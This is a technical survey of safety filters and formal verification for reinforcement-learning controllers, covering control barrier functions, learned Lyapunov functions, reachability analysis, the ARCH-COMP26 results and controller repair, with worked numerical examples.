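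Actuator limits are a problem when the action affects the constraint only indirectly. For the car approaching an obstacle, let h be the distance d. It changes at a rate of −v, where v is the car's speed. The brakes can't change v instantly, so the barrier condition doesn't involve braking. A common solution is to apply the condition twice. The first application requires v ≤ αd, and the second requires the car to brake early enough to stay within that limit. When v = αd, the car must decelerate at αv or more. With α = 1 and a speed of 30 metres per second, that is 30 metres per second squared, but the brakes can deliver only 8, so the filter's guarantee doesn't hold.

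Lowering α to 0.27 makes the guarantee achievable, but the car must then be at least 112 metres from the obstacle at that speed, twice its actual stopping distance. The function h = d − v²/16 avoids this extra distance because it measures the distance left over after full braking. It can be used here because there is a formula for the car's stopping distance, but few machines have such a formula. In the drone tests, the barrier filter adjusted only the thrust, since the drone's rotation affects its height even more indirectly. This restriction probably contributed to the large position error.

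Conflicting constraints can leave no permitted action. Suppose x must stay between 0.8 and 1 and the filter allows for a push of 0.3 in either direction, with α = 2. At the midpoint, x = 0.9, the upper limit requires u ≤ −0.1 and the lower limit requires u ≥ 0.1. Raising α to 3 resolves this conflict, but on a complicated machine the conflict may arise only in a few unusual states. Kushwaha and Biron list this infeasibility among the open problems for barrier methods.

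Digital filters also hold each action until the next measurement. In the example, the remaining distance 1 − x is multiplied by 1 − αΔt at each step, where Δt is the time between steps. With α = 2, the plant overshoots only if Δt exceeds half a second. With α = 20, the limit is a twentieth of a second, so a filter that allows larger pushes has to run faster.

A curved boundary adds a small error even at a high rate. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove for a point whose velocity is the action that after k steps

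h ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ × h₀ − μ / (αΔt)

where h₀ is the starting value and μ is the largest error per step from treating the boundary as straight. The result requires αΔt to be at most 1 and the motion to stay in a bounded region. For a robot that moves at 1 metre per second along the inside of a circle with a radius of 1 metre, at 50 steps a second and α = 2, μ is about 0.2 millimetres. The robot can therefore end up 5 millimetres outside the circle, which a slightly smaller circle in the filter would fix.

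### Safe but stuck

A filter that respects every limit can still stop a stable controller from reaching its target. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) showed this with a point that moves in a plane towards the origin and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). In the simulation, points that started above the obstacle stopped permanently on top of it, at (0, 4.5). One that started well off to the side, at (4, 4), didn't reach the origin either.

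A simple version of the controller, with velocity (−6x₁, −x₂), shows why. It corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones. At (0, 4.5) it commands a velocity of (0, −4.5), straight into the obstacle. The filter removes this downward motion, so the point stops. If something nudges the point slightly to the right, it would slide further down the obstacle's slope, but the strong sideways correction pushes it back to the top. The new equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable. If the controller instead corrects both directions equally, with velocity (−x₁, −x₂), the sideways correction is too weak to stop the sliding, and even a tiny nudge sends the point around the obstacle.

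The controller that Reis and colleagues studied computes its action in a single optimisation. The barrier condition is strict, while the requirement to approach the target is soft, so that the optimisation always has a solution. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, found that such controllers can also get stuck in the middle of the safe set, far from any limit. Consider the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u, with V = x²/2 as the Lyapunov function and a soft requirement that V fall at a rate of at least V. The optimisation minimises u² + pδ², where δ is the amount by which the plant misses that requirement. The action then works out as

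u = −1.5x³ / (1/p + x²)

With p = 200, the plant settles at 0.1 or −0.1, and the target at zero is unstable. Near the target, the optimisation penalises missing the requirement less than it penalises acting.

Tan and Dimarogonas modified the optimisation to eliminate all the unwanted equilibria inside the set and one type on its boundary. Their version also makes the target locally asymptotically stable, but other boundary equilibria remain. Reis and colleagues removed the boundary equilibria by rotating the Lyapunov function as the point approaches an obstacle. Their proof requires a convex barrier function and enough actuators to push the state in every direction.

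Learned policies more often run with a separate safety filter. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, analysed such filters for a controller that, without the filter, reaches its target from every starting state. In this case, the filter creates unwanted equilibria only on the boundary of the safe set. Their positions don't depend on α or on which barrier function describes the set, so changing either can't remove them.

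In a plane with one bounded obstacle, under mild conditions, there is always at least one equilibrium away from the target where the machine can get stuck. Some runs pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and there is a starting point between them from which the machine does neither. If there is only one such equilibrium, nearly all runs still reach the target, because the slightest disturbance dislodges the machine. If there are three, one is stable, and every run that starts in its region of attraction ends there instead of at the target.

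The machine may also never come to rest. In a three-dimensional example from Mestres and colleagues, the plant would settle at its target without any control, but adding a filter that keeps it out of a ball of radius 1 makes some runs circle on the ball's surface forever, once every 6.3 seconds. They also prove that any linear plant with fewer actuators than states has some safe set in which every controller sends certain runs off to infinity. These results assume an exact model and unlimited actuators, so even an ideal filter can cause such behaviour.

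A chemical reactor held at its temperature limit is a more serious problem than a delivery robot stuck beside a bin, because the reactor has no margin left for the next disturbance.

### Training with the filter on

If a policy trains without a safety filter, the filter may keep having to correct its actions in operation. Yang and colleagues therefore filter the actions during training and also change the reward. The policy loses reward when its own action would break the barrier condition and when the filter has to change that action a lot. They want the policy to learn to stay within the limits by itself, so that the robot can run without a filter.

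They tested the idea with a simulated point that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no filter | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Changed reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and changed reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Without the filter, the policy that had trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. The filter had corrected its dangerous actions without reducing the reward, so training had not discouraged them. Yun and colleagues saw a more extreme result when they removed the filter from their trained drone policy, with violations in every run.

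Most of the improvement in the unfiltered policies came from the changed reward. Adding the filter in training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. When the motion included random disturbances, the increase was 4.1 points, so the filter seemed to help there.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, whereas with a policy from ordinary training it caught its feet on them and stumbled. They argue that leaving out the filter suits a humanoid, because its noisy measurements make a filter hard to run. But they give no failure rate for these demonstrations, and their theorem doesn't cover the robot, because it assumes a filter and a point that moves exactly as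 commanded. In the simulated navigation task, about one run in 14 failed without the filter, compared with one in 100 with it.

### What the newest guarantees assume

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter doesn't reduce performance, although many researchers have believed that filters inevitably do. The proof treats the filter as part of the plant, so the policy faces an ordinary learning problem in which every action is safe. The best policy for that problem, run with the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a limit.

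A perfect filter blocks an action only if it could take the plant out of the viability kernel, the set of states from which the plant can still be kept within its constraints. The theorem applies only when such a filter exists, every run starts inside the kernel, the dynamics never change, and the learning algorithm converges to the best policy. Engineers can rarely compute the kernel, so the theorem describes an ideal case. A more cautious filter can still guarantee safety, but it may rule out the best policies.

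Oh and colleagues tested two approximate safety filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. It had no violations during training on either of two tasks, with five training runs per task. The second used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It had some violations, though fewer than CPO or SAC without a filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

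PS2-RL, the method of Yun and colleagues, also relies on a backup manoeuvre. The engineer first proves that a simple controller keeps the machine inside a small region around an equilibrium. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to reach that region quickly from as many states as possible. In operation, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and permits only actions that leave the policy able to reach the region. The backup policy itself needs no proof, because the simulation shows whether it works from the current state.

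A better backup policy makes the filter less restrictive. For the drone, the learned backup recovered from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for a conventional one, and the position error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. The drone has ten state variables, too many for a grid-based calculation, yet each decision took only 0.62 milliseconds. The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model, a start from which the backup policy can recover, and a sufficiently high control rate. It does not cover wind or a weak motor, and the tests took place in simulation.

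Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume a known model. Their controller learns both the dynamics and the barrier function from data, and its guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. Suppose the barrier function h starts at 1, may fall by 1 per cent a step on average and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02 per step. An earlier theorem, using only the fact that h lies between −1 and 1, bounds the probability of leaving within 100 steps at 68 per cent. The new bound, which also uses the normal distribution of the disturbances, is about 9 per cent.

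At 50 steps a second, the bound allows a 9 per cent chance of failure in two seconds, which would be far too high for most machines, although the true probability may be much lower. The bound applies only if the real plant meets the barrier condition. The controller checks that condition with its learned model, so an error in the model can invalidate the guarantee without any visible sign.

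## What can be proved about a neural network in a feedback loop?

Before a machine starts, an engineer can try to prove how the closed loop will behave from every state in a region, including states that no test would visit. Researchers mostly use Lyapunov functions, which can prove stability, and reachability analysis, which can prove that the plant respects its constraints. Both methods need the trained network's parameters and a mathematical model of the plant.

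### Learning a Lyapunov function

Neural policies rarely come with a known Lyapunov function, so researchers train a second network to serve as one, but training alone does not guarantee that this network is a valid Lyapunov function. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three methods that learn a Lyapunov function V together with a policy, and marks the states in simulated runs at which V does not decrease. Two of the methods produced many more such states than the third.

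Researchers therefore alternate between training and checking:

1. Train the policy and a candidate V on sampled states, so that V falls along the motion.
2. Search the region for a state where V does not fall. Such a state is a counterexample.
3. Add the counterexamples to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more, run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that V falls everywhere in the region. If it finds another counterexample, return to step 3.

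The earlier object on a line has position p, velocity v and a controller that sets its acceleration to −p − v. If the first candidate is V = p² + v², it changes at the rate −2v², which is zero whenever the object is momentarily at rest, so the search returns a state such as p = 0.5, v = 0. Training then has to adjust V until it decreases there too. The function that Hobbs and colleagues used, 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v², does so because its rate of change is −0.2p² − 2v². The first candidate failed even though the controller was stable.

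Because a region contains infinitely many states, a verifier divides it into boxes and calculates an upper limit on V's rate of change in each box. In Tedrake's example, where x changes at the rate −x + x³, the function V = ½x² changes at the rate −x² + x⁴. In a box from a to b, −x² is at most −a² and x⁴ is at most b⁴, so V falls throughout the box if b² < a. The box from 0.1 to 0.9 fails this check, although V does fall everywhere in it. Five smaller boxes with edges at 0.1, 0.3, 0.54, 0.73, 0.85 and 0.9 all pass, which proves that V falls for every x from 0.1 to 0.9.

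When the loop contains a neural network, the verifier must also bound the network's output over each box. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tightens these bounds by using the slope and curvature of the function. Each box then takes slightly longer to check, but the verifier has to check far fewer of them. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) turns the check into an optimisation problem with continuous and integer variables, and enlarges the verified region in stages.

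In the example, no box that touches zero can pass the check, because b² would have to be less than zero. Learned functions cause a similar problem, so many proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that V falls everywhere between an outer level set and a small inner one. Every run that starts in the outer set then enters the inner one and stays there. This property is called practical stability. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also covers the neighbourhood of the target, for a simulated levitating iron ball. It uses a verifier to check V away from the target and the eigenvalues of a linear approximation to establish convergence close to it.

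### How far these proofs reach

The search for counterexamples works only if the policy is already close to stabilising the plant. Li and colleagues therefore begin with a separate training stage, in which they train V to approximate a function that is 0 at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. The function shows roughly where the edge is, so the algorithm can pick training states on both sides of it.

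| Plant | State variables | What Li and colleagues established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small problems, such as a pendulum | 2 | Practical stability | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Practical stability | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Forward invariance of one set | 58 hours |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; a million simulated runs converged | – |

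An older verifier, dReal, took between two minutes and eleven hours on the two-variable problems. For the pole on a cart, the verified region has a volume of about 306, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier method. This is 330 times the volume, but in four dimensions that is equivalent to a box only about four times as wide in each direction.

After the first training stage alone, all the pole-balancing controllers passed a test with simulated runs, but none passed formal verification. The controllers may still have been stable, since the fault may have been in V. For the twelve-variable drone, longer searches after training often still found counterexamples, so the million successful runs are evidence about the policy but do not show that V is valid.

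### Following every possible motion

Reachability analysis, which needs no Lyapunov function, starts with a set of states and encloses it in a simple shape, such as a box. It then uses bounds on the network's actions in that shape to calculate a new shape that contains every state the plant could reach by the next control step, and repeats this step by step. The calculation must also cover the motion between control steps. If none of the shapes touches a forbidden state before time T, no run from the starting set breaks a limit before T.

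The shapes usually include some states that the plant cannot reach, and the loop can amplify this error. Suppose x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and the policy is u = −0.8x, which reduces x to 40 per cent of its value at every step. If x is between −1 and 1, u is between −0.8 and 0.8. A program that combines these two ranges without tracking how u depends on x gives a range of −2 to 2 for the next state. After ten steps, the computed range is 1,024 times as wide as at the start, while the real range has shrunk almost to zero.

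Better tools track how the action depends on the state. Suppose a tool shows that a network's action is always within 0.05 of −0.8x while x is between −1 and 1. The next state is then within 0.05 of 0.4x, so it lies between −0.45 and 0.45. This range is inside the original one, so the same calculation applies at every later step and x always stays between −1 and 1.

Without such a result, the proof covers the system only up to time T. The system x(t+1) = 1.01x(t), which exceeded its limit at step 463, would pass a 200-step reachability proof just as it passed a 200-step test. Even a reachability proof that covers all time may not establish stability. For example, it could show that the toy car with a correction factor of 40 stays between 20 and 30 metres per second, although the car's speed never settles.

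| | Lyapunov function | Reachability analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Yes, from every state in the verified region | Not in general |
| Constraint satisfaction | Only if the verified level set lies within the limits | Yes, from every state in the starting set |
| Time covered | Unlimited | Up to T, or unlimited if a later set fits inside an earlier one |

### The 2026 competition

Research groups run their reachability tools on a shared set of neural control problems every year. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 problems. These are some of them:

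| Problem | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance from the car ahead | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Drone climbs to a target height | 12 | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Pole on a cart settles upright | 4 | 10 s | CORA proved it in 4 minutes, but only for a smaller starting set |
| Aircraft stays within limits | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation, in 2 to 7 seconds |
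| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it |

These results can look stronger than they are if judged only by the number of state variables. The drone's six position and velocity components may each start anywhere within 0.4 of zero, but its angles and rotation rates must start at exactly zero. JuliaReach's team could prove the result only after making those six ranges 100 times narrower. For the pole on a cart, CORA's team reduced each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves about 2.6 per cent of the original volume of starting states.

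The docking problem has only four state variables, and the simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosing sets grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach proved the result for half the original range of starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's position.

The competition's networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The list of solved problems hardly changed from 2025, but JuliaReach became much faster on some of them, reducing the time for one proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

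### Training a policy so that it can pass

Most of the competition's controllers are not described as products of reinforcement learning, and several were trained to copy a conventional controller. The navigation problem, however, allows a direct comparison of two reinforcement learning methods. A robot with four state variables has to drive round an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. One policy was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with a method that *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced, which trains on whole sets of states at a time. This method takes account of how the network acts across each set, which makes the network's output easier to bound.

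Both policies were tested from the same small square of starting positions, 0.2 units wide. CORA verified the ordinary policy in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds for the ordinary policy, after splitting the square into 640 pieces, and 22 seconds for the set-trained one, with 25 pieces. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained policy. An ordinary policy can be verified, but it takes much more computing time, and these times are for a small network and six seconds of motion.

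The contrast is sharper for stability. Long and colleagues trained certificates for already trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC policies (TD-MPC plans with a learned model) and for policies trained jointly with their certificates. As in their linear example, V may rise for a few steps as long as a weighted average falls.

| Plant | Ordinary reinforcement learning policies | Policies trained with their certificate |
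|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | Condition held at all 10,000 sampled states; no verified region | Verified region of 43, or 90 with a three-step average |
| Pole on a cart, 4 variables | Condition held at all 1,000,000 sampled states; no verified region | Not tested |
| Drone in a plane, 6 variables | Not tested | Verified region of 103, or 114 with a three-step average |

The 10,000 successful samples are strong evidence, but the condition could still fail in up to 0.03 per cent of the states. Long and colleagues write that formally verifying such policies, with their certificates and learned weights, remains computationally difficult, and that they have not yet applied their method to humanoids.

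An ordinary SAC policy can swing up a pendulum with a weak motor from any position. According to Long and colleagues, earlier verified regions for this task typically covered only a small neighbourhood of the upright position. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a policy that works almost everywhere but has no proof and one with a proof that covers a smaller region.

Because the three-step average allows V to rise temporarily, the plant can leave the verified region before it converges. The verifier separately checks that the plant stays within a larger box, so the engineer has to compare the machine's limits with that box.

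### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining a policy after it fails verification can introduce new faults elsewhere. ReachECO, a repair method by Kresse and colleagues, instead changes the policy only in selected places. It works on policies that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. Kresse and colleagues use trained networks that convert exactly into digital circuits with this structure.

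ReachECO follows boxes of states forward from the starting set. When a box could lead to a forbidden state, the program looks for another action that keeps every state in the box safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks there for an action with a safe continuation. Repairs for different boxes may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one set of actions that works for all of these boxes. The forward calculation then resumes with the repaired policy. The program ends with a proof or returns "unknown".

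Kresse and colleagues first tested ReachECO on a problem with two state variables, in which a car must not hit the car ahead. Within a chosen range, the starting set covered about 96 per cent of the states from which the car could still avoid a collision. ReachECO repaired all five trained policies and proved them safe for all time. This took about 19 seconds when the program was given only the definition of a collision, and 2 seconds when it was also given a formula for the lost states. With the same formula, a method that retrained the policy took 25 seconds and changed about 97 per cent of its behaviour, compared with 8 per cent for ReachECO. The repaired policies also earned more reward, 3,861 on average instead of 2,434.

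On a docking task from the competition, ReachECO certified all three policies as safe until the spacecraft docked. For the policy with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, fewer than one in 100,000. Part of this success probably comes from the policies' simpler form, since the competition's tools had to analyse an ordinary network.

In a third task, a simulated car had no violations in 1,000 runs, but reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The simulated runs almost never visited several of the repaired regions. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the original policy had a rare fault there or whether the enclosing boxes were too large.

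The researchers have demonstrated the method only on plants with few state variables, and they wrote the enclosure calculations separately for each task. The search takes a lot of computation when a repair requires looking many steps ahead. The method repairs only constraint violations, not instability.

### Why no method can settle every case

Faster computers will not remove every failure to find a proof. In 2001, Vincent Blondel and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every saturated linear system whether it is stable. These systems have the form

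x(t+1) = sat(A x(t))

where A is a matrix and sat cuts every state variable off at −1 and 1. Stability here means asymptotic stability from every starting state.

The result extends to neural networks because a network can compute the saturation exactly. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any number x,

sat(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

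At x = 2, for example, this gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. A policy with one hidden layer and two neurons per state variable can therefore output sat(Ax). If the plant moves to whatever state the policy outputs, x(t+1) = u(t), the closed loop is a saturated linear system. No program can decide stability for every saturated linear system, so none can decide it for every ReLU policy in a loop, even with a perfect model of the plant.

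Proofs about individual policies are still possible. Suppose the absolute values in each row of A add up to at most 0.9. Saturation never increases a number's absolute value, so the largest absolute value among the state variables shrinks by at least a tenth at every step. That largest value is a Lyapunov function, so the loop is stable. This argument covers infinitely many systems. Blondel and colleagues' theorem means only that any such method must leave some systems undecided. When a method can't decide whether the loop is stable, a designer can train a different policy.

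When a ReLU policy controls a linear plant for a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many cases to check, because each neuron is either on or off at each step. But 100 neurons over ten steps allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. For the small networks in the competition, computing time and loose bounds are bigger obstacles than undecidability.

### When the plant differs from the model

A valid proof can still fail to protect a machine, because it covers only the model's equations. In one problem from the competition, a pendulum must be within a certain range of angles between 0.5 and 1 second after the start. Three tools proved that it would be, with a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modelled the controller as updating continuously and found a run in which the pendulum was outside the range during that time. Both results are correct for their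 own model. The stability proofs of Li and colleagues also assume continuous updates, so they would need a further argument to cover a digital controller.

Sometimes the model itself comes from data. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) certifies heating and cooling policies in a building simulator whose equations are too complicated to bound by hand, so it estimates from recorded runs how sensitive the temperatures are to changes. Even with noise-free data, the largest sensitivity observed can be lower than the true maximum, though never higher, so without an extra margin the estimate can make a policy appear safer than it is.

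Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, train policies directly through a known model and derive a guarantee from a finite number of samples. Because the safety margin can change only so fast from one state to the next, a sample with a positive margin guarantees that nearby states are safe too. If the margin is 0.2 at one state and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, every state within 0.05 is also safe. The navigation results, in which two tools verified an ordinary reinforcement learning policy after training, contradict their claim that such certificates are "structurally unattainable" with reinforcement learning. The tools needed a model for the proof, but it didn't matter how the policy had learned. Wu and Drgoňa's guarantee also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that a safe sequence of actions exists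 from every permitted starting state.

Engineers can make a proof less dependent on the exact model by adding a disturbance with a known maximum size to the model. In the reachability example, the next state was within 0.05 of 0.4x. With a disturbance of up to D, the range from −1 to 1 remains forward invariant if 0.4 + 0.05 + D is at most 1, so D can be as large as 0.55. The proof covers every plant whose next state differs from the model's by no more than 0.55. For example, the plant might multiply x by 1.5 instead of 1.2 and have a motor 20 per cent weaker than expected. These errors change the next state by at most 0.47, so x stays between −1 and 1.

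The stability guarantee weakens as the allowed disturbance grows. Without any disturbance, x ends up within about 0.08 of the target. With D = 0.1, it is guaranteed only to end up within 0.25, and with D = 0.55, within 1. The real plant's disturbance must also stay within the bound D, and the competition's problems allow for little disturbance. In its vehicle problem with a disturbance, the disturbance can change the speed by at most 0.001 over the ten seconds.

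A monitor can check the bound during operation by comparing each measured state with the model's prediction. In the example, it would sound an alarm whenever the two differ by more than 0.55. Suppose x is 1 and the first correction arrives one step late. The model predicts 0.4 but x rises to 1.2, so the alarm sounds only after the plant has left the proven range. A fallback controller can bring the plant back, because full effort works from any x below 5. But if the machine's limit is 1, the plant has already violated it. The engineer therefore needs a margin between the proven range and the limit, and a fallback that works from any state in that margin.

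Some errors never trigger the alarm. If the sensor reads 0.3 too low, the measured state differs from the prediction by only 0.06 at each step, because the same error affects both. With the policy u = −0.8x, the plant then settles at 0.4 while the sensor shows 0.1.
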